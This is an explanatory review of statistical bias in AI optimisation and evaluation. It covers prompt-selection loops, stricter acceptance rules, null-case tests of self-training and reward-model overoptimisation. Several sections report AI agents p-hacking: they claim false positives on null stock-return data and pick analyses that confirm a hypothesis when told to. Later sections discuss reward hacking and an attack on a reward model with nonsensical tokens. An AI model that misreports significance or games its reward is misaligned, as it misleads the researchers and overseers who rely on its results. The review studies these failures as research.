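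Hu and Tang call this possible effect *lock-in*. The incumbent's past luck makes it harder for later candidates to beat, unless they share that luck because they are rewrites of the same text. In the planned study with 16 questions, changes accepted against an already selected incumbent overstated their gains by 5.2 points on average, while the formula gives 9.7 for a fresh set.

These smaller errors still add up. The incumbent's excess score, measured relative to the starting instruction's, averaged 7.6 points in the first three rounds and 13.6 in the last ten. Hu and Tang could not tell whether lock-in also blocked useful changes, because most late candidates that seemed to be real improvements had gains too small to distinguish from zero, even with 600 held-out questions.

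Drawing new selection questions every round would remove lock-in, but it did not help in the one setting where Hu and Tang tried it. With new questions, the loops accepted 33 changes over three runs instead of 16, and held-out accuracy rose by 14.4 points instead of 21.3. When most proposals are harmful, each new draw gives bad ones another chance to score well. Three runs are too few to be conclusive, and the new-question runs also had fewer valid candidates per round.

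### Testing each change before accepting it

If a system accepts bad changes because they scored well by luck, a stricter rule should keep them out. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) describes greedy acceptance as uncontrolled adaptive multiple testing, because a system may compare hundreds of versions on the same few questions.

PACE is a replacement rule based on betting. It runs the incumbent and a candidate on the same questions and ignores any that both get right or both get wrong. It keeps a running total that starts at 1, multiplying it by 1.5 when only the candidate is right and by 0.5 when only the incumbent is right. It accepts the candidate if the total reaches 20 and rejects it if the questions run out first.

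This is equivalent to betting half of one's money on the candidate each time. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the bets are fair at best, and the expected total never rises above 1. By Ville's inequality, the total then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The test is *anytime-valid*, meaning this limit holds even if someone checks the total after every question and stops as soon as it is high enough. Checking an ordinary 5% test repeatedly in this way would produce false positives more than 5% of the time.

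Eight wins in a row are strong enough evidence, since 1.5^8 is about 25.6, but one loss raises the requirement to ten wins.

ZayxShawn tested the rule on small Qwen2.5 models, with 40 questions for selecting changes and 120 separate questions for judging the accepted ones. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, and removing it could greatly improve the model's accuracy. Greedy acceptance made about three changes per run, and 30% to 42% of them brought no improvement on the separate questions. PACE accepted only the removal of the harmful instruction. Both rules raised the accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model by 57 points. For the 3-billion-parameter model, PACE raised accuracy by 74 points and greedy acceptance by 54, but the greedy results varied so much over five runs that the difference could be chance.

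In a second experiment, no large improvement was available, and the models' answers varied randomly from one attempt to the next. Greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 changes per run, of which 72% to 100% brought no improvement. PACE made fewer than one change per run. Under greedy acceptance, the smallest model's accuracy fell by 4.9 points, but the largest model's did not change, so many of the changes that brought no improvement were also harmless.

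PACE's 5% limit applies to each decision separately, so it could accept an average of five out of 100 useless candidates. The limit also holds only if each candidate is chosen without reference to the questions that test it. Hu and Tang point out that picking the best of several candidates before the test, or reusing the questions across rounds, removes the guarantee.

### Why stricter rules did not improve whole runs

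Hu and Tang compared greedy acceptance with three other rules over whole runs in their planned study:

- McNemar's test accepts the best candidate only if it wins significantly more of the questions on which it and the incumbent differ.
- Select-then-confirm chooses a candidate on half of the questions and accepts it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half.
- A Bayesian rule uses earlier runs to estimate how good proposals usually are, and accepts a candidate only if its expected true gain is positive.

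None of the alternatives reliably beat greedy acceptance. With 16 questions, the Bayesian rule ended 2.1 points behind on average and select-then-confirm 1.6 points behind, though neither difference was statistically significant. On TREC, McNemar's test ended 7.4 points behind with the smaller model and 12.3 points behind with the larger one. The Bayesian rule's comparison could have detected an improvement of about 3 points, so a smaller benefit remains possible.

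They applied PACE itself only to single decisions, but tried a related betting test in preliminary whole runs. With 16 TREC questions, the test accepted no changes in three runs, while greedy acceptance gained 15.8 points. With 64 questions, the test gained 16.0 points and greedy acceptance gained 17.8. The test's final score was much more accurate, within half a point of held-out accuracy, compared with a gap of 7.4 points for greedy acceptance.

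Stricter rules did help with isolated decisions on fresh questions. With 16 questions, the average greedy decision lowered accuracy by 0.47 points, and the Bayesian rule did 0.77 points better. This advantage may disappear over a whole run, because lock-in may already make greedy acceptance cautious and a strict rule can reject the early changes that bring most of the benefit.

The results probably differ from ZayxShawn's partly because the available improvements differed in size. In ZayxShawn's experiment, removing the harmful instruction raised accuracy by more than 50 points, which any reasonable test would detect with 40 questions. In Hu and Tang's experiment on TREC, first-round rewrites by Qwen2.5 models added only about 5 to 7 points on average, far too little to confirm with 16 questions. When ZayxShawn planted a milder fault that lowered accuracy by about 18 points, PACE recovered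 14 of them and greedy acceptance recovered all 18.

Randomness in the answers may explain another part. Hu and Tang scored each instruction once per question and stored the result, so an incumbent that scored high by luck kept that score. If a system rescores its incumbent every round and its answers vary, a lucky score does not last, and greedy acceptance loses the protection of lock-in.

### Limits on errors over a whole run

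Other researchers have tried to control errors across all the decisions in a run. *SGM* (2025) describes a rule that limits the probability of accepting even one change that is not an improvement. In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026), each proposed edit uses a shrinking share of a fixed error budget, so the total stays within the budget however many edits follow. The paper takes its individual tests from published work in statistics but does not prove that the combined system is safe.

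*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) sets a less strict goal. Its method, TRUST, limits the expected share of accepted changes that make the system worse by more than a set tolerance, much as the Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the share of discoveries that are false. Each accepted change loosens the standard for later ones, because one mistake is a smaller share of ten accepted changes than of two. TRUST requires more evidence when it reuses questions.

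In tests with two language models on three benchmarks, 2.78% of the changes TRUST accepted were inferior, compared with 45.59% under greedy acceptance. TRUST also had the highest average final gain of the rules compared, at 24.84 points. This is the best evidence so far that a statistical rule can improve a whole run, which Hu and Tang did not test. TRUST's guarantee assumes a limit on the bias from reusing questions. Users have to choose that limit, and the guarantee no longer holds if they set it too low.

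Another approach is to reveal less about the selection set. *TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) proves that one set of questions can be reused for many decisions if the program that proposes changes learns only whether each change was accepted. Blum and Hardt's Ladder relies on the same principle. For example, a run of 20 decisions with at most 3 acceptances has no more than 21³, or 9,261, possible histories to correct for. The program would have to learn from its mistakes on other questions, because seeing its failures on the selection set would reveal far more than whether a change was accepted.

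### Correcting the report

Developers can also let the search run as it likes and correct only the score they report. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a method called SIREN for this purpose. It starts after the search has ended, with a fixed shortlist of candidates and a pool of questions that the search never used:

1. It splits the pool at random into two halves.
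2. It scores the candidates on one half and gives higher-scoring ones more weight.
3. It calculates the weighted average of the candidates' scores on the other half.
4. It repeats this with new splits, ten times in the main experiments, and averages the results.

It then estimates the uncertainty by randomly reweighting the questions, which avoids having to repeat the search.

In a simulation with 500 questions and equally good candidates, the best score was 1.5 points too high with 3 candidates and 4.0 points too high with 50. SIREN's error was at most 0.3 points. When Zhang and colleagues compared two equally good systems by their best scores, the one with 50 candidates beat the one with 3 in 94% of trials. A developer can therefore rank higher on best scores just by testing more candidates.

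SIREN's advantage on real models is less clear. Zhang and colleagues tuned prompts for 11 language models on mathematics and law questions. The best candidate's score was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above SIREN's target, while SIREN's estimate was off by 0.2 points or less. But that target is the performance of a weighted mixture of the shortlist, and developers would normally deploy only the best candidate. At the setting used in these experiments, a candidate that scores 10 points higher than another gets only about 11% more weight, so the mixture performs much like the average candidate.

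When Zhang and colleagues judged each method against its own target on fresh data, the difference disappeared. The average error was 0.22 points for the best candidate's score and 0.24 for SIREN. Much of the apparent bias in the earlier comparison came from measuring a different quantity.

A simpler remedy is to measure the gain again on unused questions, as Hu and Tang did in an audit with 64 of them. In runs with 16 selection questions, the loop's own score overstated the gain by 10.8 points on average, and its typical (root-mean-square) error was 15.5 points. The audit removed the average bias and cut the typical error to 5.7 points. It required 128 extra answers (64 each from the starting and current instructions), a tenth of the 1,280 the loop needed to score its candidates.

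An error of 5.7 points is still almost as large as the average true gain of 6.2 points in those runs. Doubling the audit to 128 questions only reduced the error to 4.4 points. A small audit can expose a false gain of 20 points, but confirming a real gain of 2 or 3 points would take several hundred questions.

### Inflated scores and reward hacking

A system's score can be inflated without the system getting worse. In the planned study, greedy loops with 16 questions raised their Banking77 selection scores by 12.5 points, while held-out accuracy changed by −0.6 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. On TREC, GEPA's validation score showed twice the real gain, but the real gain was still 19 points. These tasks have known correct answers, so each question's score accurately measured what the developers wanted. The error came from using too few questions to choose among too many candidates,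 and fresh questions revealed it. Fresh questions would not reveal a prompt that hacks its reward by following hints that point to wrong answers.

Chance can also lower accuracy when most changes are harmful. Hu and Tang prove that if every rewrite lowers accuracy by the same amount and each round uses fresh questions, greedy acceptance will keep taking some of these rewrites, and accuracy will drift down even though each accepted one looks like a gain. The fall in ZayxShawn's smallest model fits this pattern. Performance on one category of task can also collapse while the overall average rises, as happened at some point in 13 of 30 prompt-editing runs by Hamm and Zhang. It never happened when their rule compared every category with its starting level or its best level so far.

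## What do AI systems appear to find when there is nothing to find?

Uploading random numbers to Google Correlate showed how strong a match the tool could return by chance. Researchers can test AI systems the same way, by running a whole procedure on a case where the true effect is zero and counting the effects it appears to find. In such tests, an untrained model seemed to gain and lose abilities, and AI agents reported that they could predict stock returns in up to 44% of datasets where returns were unpredictable.

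### An untrained model compared with itself

Xu and colleagues tested whether a language model that trains on its own answers learns to solve new problems. Average accuracy cannot show this, because a model may learn to solve some problems while failing others it used to solve, so researchers increasingly compare results problem by problem. To measure how many changes such a comparison shows by chance, Xu and colleagues ran the same tests on the trained versions and on an untrained copy of the model, Qwen3-8B.

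The model seemed to learn 6 problems and lose 9, but this comparison used only two answers per problem. The model always chose the most probable next word, which should produce the same answer every time, but the answer can depend on which other requests the server is processing. With 64 requests running at once, 16 of 200 verdicts changed between two passes. When Xu and colleagues sent the requests one at a time, 4 still changed.

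Collecting 128 answers to each problem and recording the share that were correct, the *solve rate*, gave steadier results. A problem counted as newly solved only if its solve rate rose to at least about 59%, and as lost only if it fell below about 41%. By this measure, the untrained model gained none of the 200 problems and lost one. Single answers had been misleading even where the model was reliable. For example, one of the 9 problems counted as lost from single answers had a solve rate of 90% both times.

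It is harder to tell whether training lets a model solve problems it could not solve before. An existing statistic counts a problem as newly solvable if the original model fails it in all 128 attempts and the trained model then solves it at least once in 128 attempts. Xu and colleagues applied this statistic to two evaluations of the same untrained model on 60 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics contest. The model never solved 25 of the problems in the first evaluation but solved 7 of those 25 in the second, an apparent gain of 28% without any training.

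Luck explains this easily. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, it has a 28% chance of failing 128 times in a row. It then has a 72% chance of at least one success in the next 128 attempts.

### A null measured only once

All seven problems had exactly one correct answer in the second evaluation, so requiring two cut the false rate from 7 in 25 to zero and seemed to fix the issue.

That zero came from a single comparison. The study evaluated the untrained model eleven times, once at the start of each training run. Comparing every pair of these evaluations in both orders gave 110 comparisons. When two successes were required, the false rate was 0.058 across all the comparisons and 0.136 in the worst one. One form of self-training had scored 1 in 21, or 0.048, which would have looked like a real gain if the false rate were zero. Requiring five successes lowered the false rate to 0.003,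 but the right threshold depends on the problems and the number of attempts.

A measured null is itself an estimate, so it needs repeated measurement. Xu and colleagues recalculated the false rate from every possible subset of their eleven evaluations. With four evaluations, about as many as a small study would have, the rate ranged from 0.022 to 0.098. It took nine evaluations to get consistently within 0.02 of the rate from all eleven. A theoretical calculation gave 0.044, which was too low because it assumed that a problem the model had never solved in the eleven evaluations had no chance of being solved later.

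### Which gains and losses were real

Xu and colleagues then dropped the threshold. They pooled the eleven evaluations into one baseline of 1,408 attempts per problem and used Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a difference this large if the true solve rate has not changed. They applied it to each problem separately and limited the false discovery rate to 5%.

Suppose the untrained model solved a problem in none of its 1,408 attempts and the trained model solved it in 2 of 128. If training had made no difference, the two successes could have fallen anywhere among the 1,536 attempts. The chance that both would fall in the trained model's share is

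(128/1,536) × (127/1,535) ≈ 0.007

This was low enough to count as a gain. To check the method, Xu and colleagues treated each of the eleven untrained evaluations in turn as if it came after training. None of the 660 tests found a gain, though the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.5% per test.

Some of the gains were real. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B either on solutions written by a larger model, gpt-oss-120b (*distillation*), or on its own solutions (*self-training*), using practice problems from the same source. They then looked at the 22 contest problems that the untrained model had solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts. Distillation improved results on 8 to 11 of these problems in each run, while self-training improved results on at most 2. Distillation also raised overall accuracy more, but in a regression this could not account for its advantage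 on the rarely solved problems.

The evidence is weaker for problems that the untrained model had never solved, of which there were only ten. Over three runs of each method, distillation improved results on five of them and self-training on two, a difference that could easily be chance. Distillation therefore helped with problems the untrained model could barely solve, but the study did not establish that it helped with those the model had never solved.

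Some losses were also real. On a separate set of 1,163 problems of medium difficulty, two self-training methods lost 106 and 88 problems, even though average accuracy rose in both runs. An untrained model tested equally often lost a median of 8. In more than half of the self-training losses, the solve rate fell further than it moved in any of 20 comparisons of the untrained model with itself.

Distillation appeared to do the most damage on this set, losing 177 problems, but much of that loss came from the scoring. The trained model had picked up its teacher's wordy style. After one round of training, the length limit cut off 65% of its answers, up from 17%, and the scorer marked these as wrong. Among answers that finished, accuracy rose from 66% to 85%. Repeating the test would not have removed the error, because the fault was in the scorer. Testing the untrained model could not have revealed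 it either, because that model's answers did not get longer.

### Searching for an effect in an experiment without one

AI agents that analyse data can also mislead researchers by *p-hacking*, or trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. In *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested eleven language models on experiments with no effect. They took real records from sources such as Amazon and a beer-rating site and randomly labelled each product or user as treated or untreated, without changing anything else.

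Each model had ten rounds to improve its analysis. It could choose an adjustment, which is a program that predicts outcomes from pre-experiment records to reduce noise in the estimated effect. After each round it saw the new estimate and p-value, and at the end it told an imaginary product team whether the effect was significant. Over 240 experiments per model, the models reported false positives 9.6% to 12.5% of the time, compared with a nominal rate of 5%.

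He and colleagues then applied a rule they call Lock Before Reveal. The data arrive in ten batches, and the model must fix its analysis of each batch before seeing the outcomes, which it can then use to improve its analysis of later batches. Because treatment is random within each batch and the model chooses its analysis beforehand, it cannot exploit chance patterns in that batch's outcomes. The false positive rate fell to between 5.4% and 7.9%. Unlike ordinary data splitting, the rule lets every batch count towards the final estimate.

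The models' first analyses, made before any search, gave false positives 7.5% of the time. Searching therefore added about 4 percentage points, which is less than the gap between the rate after searching and the nominal 5%. Ten independent analyses, each with a 7.5% error rate, would have produced at least one false positive 54% of the time. The actual rate was much lower because the ten analyses used the same outcomes and treatment labels, and changing the adjustment usually moves the estimate only a little.

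### Deciding whether stock returns are predictable

False positives were much more common when AI agents also chose their own standard of evidence. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, Liu (2026) gave four agents 700 months of simulated stock returns and eight possible predictors. Each agent could build a forecasting model and had to say whether the model would beat a forecast based on the average past return.

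In 110 of the datasets, the predictors had no relation to returns. GPT-6.1 Sol reported that its model would beat the average in 16% of these datasets, Claude Opus 5.5 in 34%, Qwen3-32B in 35% and GPT-6.1 Terra in 44%. A conventional regression test with Holm's correction found a predictor in 8% of them.

The agents also reported success more often when there was a weak real signal. But when Liu loosened the conventional test until it produced as many false positives as each agent did, none of the three commercial agents had a clear advantage in detecting real signals, and Qwen3-32B did worse than the test.

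In a second experiment, Liu added one sentence to the instructions. It told the commercial agents to report success only if they would reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level after allowing for every model they had tried. Liu reran Sol and Terra without the sentence for comparison, so their figures differ slightly from those above:

| Agent | False positives, no rule | False positives, 5% rule | Real signals detected, no rule | Real signals detected, 5% rule |
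|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 3% | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 0% | 59% | 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% | 1% | 71% | 15% |

The sentence made Sol and Terra far too cautious. A conventional test with a 1% false-positive rate would have detected about 25% of the real signals. The sentence specified a significance level but no method, so each agent still had to decide how to correct for its own search.

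### Asking an agent to confirm a hypothesis

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, by Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), describes a test with real data. Two agents, Claude Code and Codex, each analysed a dataset 20 times to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Earlier, 73 teams of human researchers had studied the same question with the same data. With neutral instructions, Claude Code concluded that the data supported the hypothesis in 2 runs and Codex in 3.

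Alizadeh and colleagues then told the agents to explore defensible alternatives and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code now found support in 18 of 20 runs, and Codex in 5. The estimates themselves changed little. The share of Claude Code's estimates that significantly favoured the hypothesis rose from 19% to 26%, a difference within the margin of error.

The change came mostly in how Claude Code drew its conclusions, so checking only the estimates would have missed the problem. In some plans, it set a rule in advance for what would count as support, such as requiring four of six estimates to be negative and significant. Under the new instructions, 12 plans had no such rule, and it reported support in at least 10 of those runs. Under neutral instructions, 9 plans had no such rule, and it reported support in only 2 of those runs.

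Nobody knows the real effect of immigration on these attitudes, so this was not a true null experiment and cannot give a false-positive rate. It does show that the instructions changed the conclusion.

The results conflict on whether milder hints matter. Liu told the commercial agents either that earlier research had found a real signal or that success was very unlikely. Across datasets with and without a signal, Opus reported success 61% of the time after the encouraging sentence and 32% after the discouraging one. The other two agents changed even more. Alizadeh and colleagues told their agents that they believed immigration reduced support for social policy. The number of runs supporting that claim rose only from 2 to 5 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex, which could be chance. With 20 runs per condition, a moderate effect would be hard to detect. The hints also differed in kind,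 since earlier research, unlike a personal belief, is evidence that could reasonably influence a forecast.

An agent can also reach a false positive without any search. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu et al., 2026) describes how GPT-5.4 tested whether a tumour's mutation count was related to its purity. The model identified a few extreme values but used linear regression anyway, and those values produced a highly significant result. A rank-based test found no significant relationship. A measured null would reveal this mistake only if the null data had similar extreme values.

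### Preregistering for a model that does not exist yet

Researchers often guard against p-hacking by *preregistering* a study, or publishing their analysis plan before they collect the data. Preregistration works poorly when a language model does the measuring, for example by labelling thousands of documents. The model is already available, so a researcher can try many prompts in private and preregister the one that gives the desired answer.

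Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose a remedy in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*. The researcher develops the procedure on current models, then preregisters the prompts, settings, analysis and rules for which future models are eligible. Only the result from the first eligible model released afterwards counts, because the researcher could not have tuned the prompts to a model that did not yet exist.

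They tested the idea on two tasks with nothing to find. In one, models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020, written before powerful chatbots were public, was written by AI. In the other, models judged which of two consecutive days in people's food diaries had fewer calories. Diets had not changed between the days, so the second day should have been lower about half the time. A combination of model and prompt settings counted as a successful hack if it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or the second day as lower in at least 53% of pairs.

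Across 20 models and 11 sets of prompt settings, 17 of 23 hacks in the review task failed on the next model, as did 32 of 44 in the diary task. Thomas and colleagues also preregistered their own experiment in March 2026. Of the seven hacks that had worked on the last model before that date, six failed on the first eligible model released afterwards.

The diary result is weaker evidence about tuned prompts than it seems. Only about a quarter of all usable combinations in that task reached 53%. If success on one model were unrelated to success on the next, about three-quarters of the hacks would have failed to carry over, which is close to what happened. Only two of the 44 reached 59%, the threshold for a one-sided test at the 5% level with 100 pairs. Most of these hacks may therefore have been random variation, which testing on the next model filtered out much as fresh data would. In the review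 task, about one combination in eight counted as a hack, but about a quarter of hacks carried over, so some prompts may have biased several models in the same direction, though the numbers are small.

The protocol cannot stop a hack that works on most models. It was also weaker when Thomas and colleagues simulated a researcher who chose the most promising prompt, although at least 60% of hacks still failed. A researcher could also secretly preregister many versions and report only the one that worked. Registries try to prevent this by flagging near-duplicates.

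Measuring with a new model also reuses the same data. If the participants in a diet study happened to eat less on the second day, an accurate new model would find the same drop, just as a second download of Google Trends data preserves a coincidence in what people searched for. The protocol protects against tuning the model, but only new participants could rule out luck in the sample.

The wait for the next model is short, with a median of about ten days for someone who preregistered on a random day during the ten months studied. Using a newer model without preregistering would not be enough, since four of the six models released after Thomas and colleagues preregistered their experiment could still be hacked with at least one set of prompts.

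### When a null case is cheap and when there is none

Measuring a null case, where there is no effect to find, takes little extra work when a study already contains one. Xu and colleagues needed no new experiments for their 110 comparisons, because they had evaluated the untrained model at the start of every run. In a randomised experiment, researchers can create a null case by assigning treatment labels at random to existing records, as He and colleagues did.

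A calculation can sometimes predict how many false results will appear. For solve rates on the 1,163 problems, a simple formula predicted about 3 false gains and 4 false losses, and the measured figures were 4 and 3. For single answers, the same approach predicted no changes because it relied on the assumption that the model would always repeat its answers, but 19% of the verdicts changed.

Simulated data can fail as a null case if they contain a pattern by accident. Liu first built some datasets by resampling the unexplained part of real returns, which repeated some sequences. Some agents' models forecast the next month by finding a matching earlier sequence. The sequences also recurred in the held-out months, so testing on those months would not have exposed this. Liu therefore based the main error rates on newly generated random numbers.

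For many real questions, no true null case exists. Researchers could shuffle the immigration figures among countries and years, but this would also destroy the gradual trends that make chance matches likely. Old peer reviews provide a null case only because they predate public chatbots, and nobody can assume that reviews from 2026 were written without one.

Training is difficult for a similar reason. Testing an untrained model shows how much the measurements vary, but not how much the results of training vary. Xu and colleagues ran one form of self-training three times. In the first run, the model lost about half as many problems as it gained, but in each of the other two it lost more than it gained. A true null for training would have to change the model without teaching it anything. Training on a nearly meaningless signal may not qualify, because Xu and colleagues cite research in which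 even very weak signals improved a model's performance.

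## When does optimising a proxy lower the target?

In most searches over AI outputs, some outputs are really better than others, and the winner's score is partly real quality and partly error. A harder search may increase both, increase only the error, or even pick a winner that is worse than a random choice. The result depends on how common very large errors are and whether they are related to quality.

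### When the errors are normal

Suppose an answer's score is its true value plus an error, and the two are independent and follow standard normal distributions. The score then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. On average, the best of 1,000 answers will score about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, or about 4.6. Value and error contribute equally to the variance, so on average 2.3 of this score is true value and 2.3 is error.

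The split is even because normal distributions fall off quickly. A value of 2.3 with an error of 2.3 is about 200 times as likely as a value of 0 with an error of 4.6. As in Hu and Tang's formula, the fraction of the winner's lead that is real equals the value's share of the variance. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) point out that with normal, independent errors, the expected value therefore always rises with the score, so a harder search always helps.

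### When large errors are common

Now let the error follow Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which produces extreme values far more often. The average true value of the winner becomes:

| Candidates | Normal error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.82 |
| 30 | 1.4 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.35 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 0.03 |

The best of 1,000 now scores about 14 and the best of a million about 140. A standard normal value almost never exceeds 5, so these scores must come from enormous errors, and an answer with such an error wins whatever its value. The t distribution's heavy tails matter more here than its larger variance, because a normal error with the same variance of 3 would still leave a real gain of 1.6 from 1,000 candidates.

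Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved when the real gain disappears completely. They select answers whose score exceeds a threshold and let the threshold rise. The average value of the selected answers falls back to that of an unselected answer under these conditions:

- Value and error are independent, and the value has a finite average.
- The error is subexponential, which roughly means that when the sum of two errors is very large, one of them is nearly always responsible.
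- Large values are much rarer than large errors. For some p > 1, the ratio t^p × P(V > t) / P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows.

If the error's tail instead falls faster than any exponential, as a normal distribution's does, and V has no upper bound, the average value of the selected answers grows without limit.

In the heavy-tailed case, the target falls from its peak but not below its starting point. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* notes that selecting on value plus an independent error never does worse than choosing at random. For selection to do worse than that in this model, the errors must be related to value. Suppose half of all answers are good, with a value of 1, and are scored exactly right. The other half are bad, with a value of −1, and their scores have a normal error with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2. The scorer is right on average about both kinds, but among 1,000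 answers the best-scoring bad one will get about 5, so the winner will almost certainly be bad.

### Best-of-n and KL-regularised training

How much damage heavy tails can do also depends on the method of optimisation. Researchers usually measure how far a method has moved a model with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the original model produces output y with probability Q(y) and the new one with probability P(y), the divergence is

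KL = Σ P(y) ln(P(y) / Q(y))

Its unit is the nat. For best-of-n sampling it has a simple formula. Let q be the share of the original model's outputs that score below a given output. For a random output, q is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its density is nq^(n−1), and averaging the logarithm of that density gives

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The best of 2 is 0.19 nats from the original model, the best of 1,000 is 5.9 and the best of 60,000 is 10.0.

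Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the model itself. Developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer, then train the language model to maximise its average reward minus β times the KL divergence. The ideal solution multiplies the probability of each output by a factor proportional to e^(score/β). Since the score is the value V plus the error X, this equals e^(V/β) × e^(X/β). If value and error are independent and the tails are light enough, the error factor e^(X/β) has no effect on V. Kwa and colleagues proved that in this case, lowering the penalty β raises the target without limit, again if V has no upper bound.

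When the error has heavy tails, the KL penalty offers little protection. Under the t distribution above, an error of more than a million has a probability of about 1 in 10^18. If training raises that to 1 in 100,000, the average reward rises by about 15 while the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. The other 99,999 outputs in 100,000 are unchanged, so the average target value hardly changes. If the scores were normally distributed, the same divergence could raise the average reward by only about 0.03.

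Such models exist in theory, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence would more likely both keep growing, in which case the target could still improve.

Best-of-n sampling cannot make this kind of jump, because it multiplies the probability of any output by at most n. Going from 1 in 10^18 to 1 in 100,000 would take about ten trillion candidates. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) analyse rewards whose tail probability falls roughly as e^(−x^θ), where θ = 2 resembles a normal distribution and θ below 1 means heavy tails. They prove that the average reward under best-of-n grows no faster than about (ln n)^(1/θ), whereas KL-regularised training has no such limit when θ is below 1. Their bound applies only to the proxy reward, and the real gain from best-of-n can still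 shrink to almost nothing, as the table above shows.

They propose replacing KL with Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in an output's probability more heavily. To test it, they exaggerated the extremes of a reward model's scores by raising them to powers of up to 10. The score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed under the KL penalty, but mostly rose and levelled off under the Rényi penalty. At the orders they used, Rényi divergence is never smaller than KL divergence, and they gave both the same weight, so part of the benefit may come from a stricter penalty.

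Ordinary reward models may not produce heavy-tailed scores. Kwa and colleagues examined two, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and found mostly light-tailed scores. They also searched for token sequences with very high rewards. A model that produced the best one 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in average reward, for a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. A stronger search may find larger gains. Zhang and colleagues trained a small language model to attack a newer 8-billion-parameter reward model with strings of tokens that need not make sense. Under a KL penalty, the rewards had a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, and the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell. Unlike ordinary training, the attack fed tokens directly to the reward model without the prompt.

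### The rise and fall of the gold reward

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of how optimising a reward model affects the target. Human ratings were too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the humans. This "gold" model labelled pairs of answers, and Gao and colleagues used about 90,000 of the labelled pairs to train smaller proxy models. They then optimised against the proxies and tracked the gold score. With d = √KL and the original model's score set to zero, these curves fitted well:

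Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β (a different β from the penalty weight) depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and drops below the starting point after d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose the curve's form from data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores and less decline. Adding a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence.

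For large n, d is close to √(ln n). The same quantity determines how strong a correlation a search through random queries will find, because it describes how far n draws reach into the tail of a bell curve. If 1,000 answers differ only in luck, only in quality or only in length, the top answer will be about 3.2 standard deviations above average in each case. We therefore cannot tell from the growth rate of the score which of these the search has selected, and the shared √(ln n) does not establish that reward hacking is a form of chance correlation.

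The fall in the gold score is more informative, because with normal, independent errors it could never fall as the proxy score rose. Gao and colleagues concluded that their errors broke those assumptions or that something else caused the fall. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors were related to quality, since the reward models they tested had light tails, but they could not rule out heavy tails in the models Gao and colleagues used.

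*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found similar curves for methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted the results from these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They asked how the gain depends on the number of comparisons, M, as well as on the permitted divergence, K. It grew roughly as

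√(min(ln M, K))

and this formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. Once K exceeds about ln M, the comparisons contain too little information to support further gains. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by a factor of only about 1.4.

Aouad and colleagues compare the process to choosing among independent normal draws using noisy comparisons, which is close to the statisticians' problem. Their set-up favours this result because the gold model itself supplied the labels, so the proxies' errors came from too little data, random noise in the labels or the limits of a small model. If human raters consistently prefer long answers, a million comparisons will train the reward model to reproduce that preference more accurately.

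### Errors that repeat

In the first example, the winner scored 4.6 and had a true value of 2.3. Nothing in that calculation depends on whether the error would recur if someone scored the same answer again. A second scoring gives very different results in the two cases:

| Type of error | Score when chosen | Score when tested again | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| New error each time | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
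| Same error each time | 4.6 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

With measurement noise, the second score reveals the overstatement. With a scorer fault, it only confirms the inflated score.

An error can also change from one type to the other. If a reward model's training data happen to contain several excellent answers with bullet points, the model may learn to reward bullet points. The correlation arose by chance, so a reward model trained on new comparisons would probably not learn it. But once training ends, the error is part of the model, and new prompts will not remove it. If the raters themselves favour bullet points, new comparisons will not remove it either.

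"Fresh data" can therefore mean new prompts, new comparisons or new raters, and each can expose errors that the previous one does not.

### Padding answers

Answer length shows how a sound statistical finding can become a fault in a scorer. Suppose length and quality have a correlation of 0.3 across 10,000 rated answers. That is about 31 standard errors from zero, and a Bonferroni correction for ten million candidate features would require only about 6. The correlation is real, and a reward model that uses length will predict ratings better on new answers from the same source.

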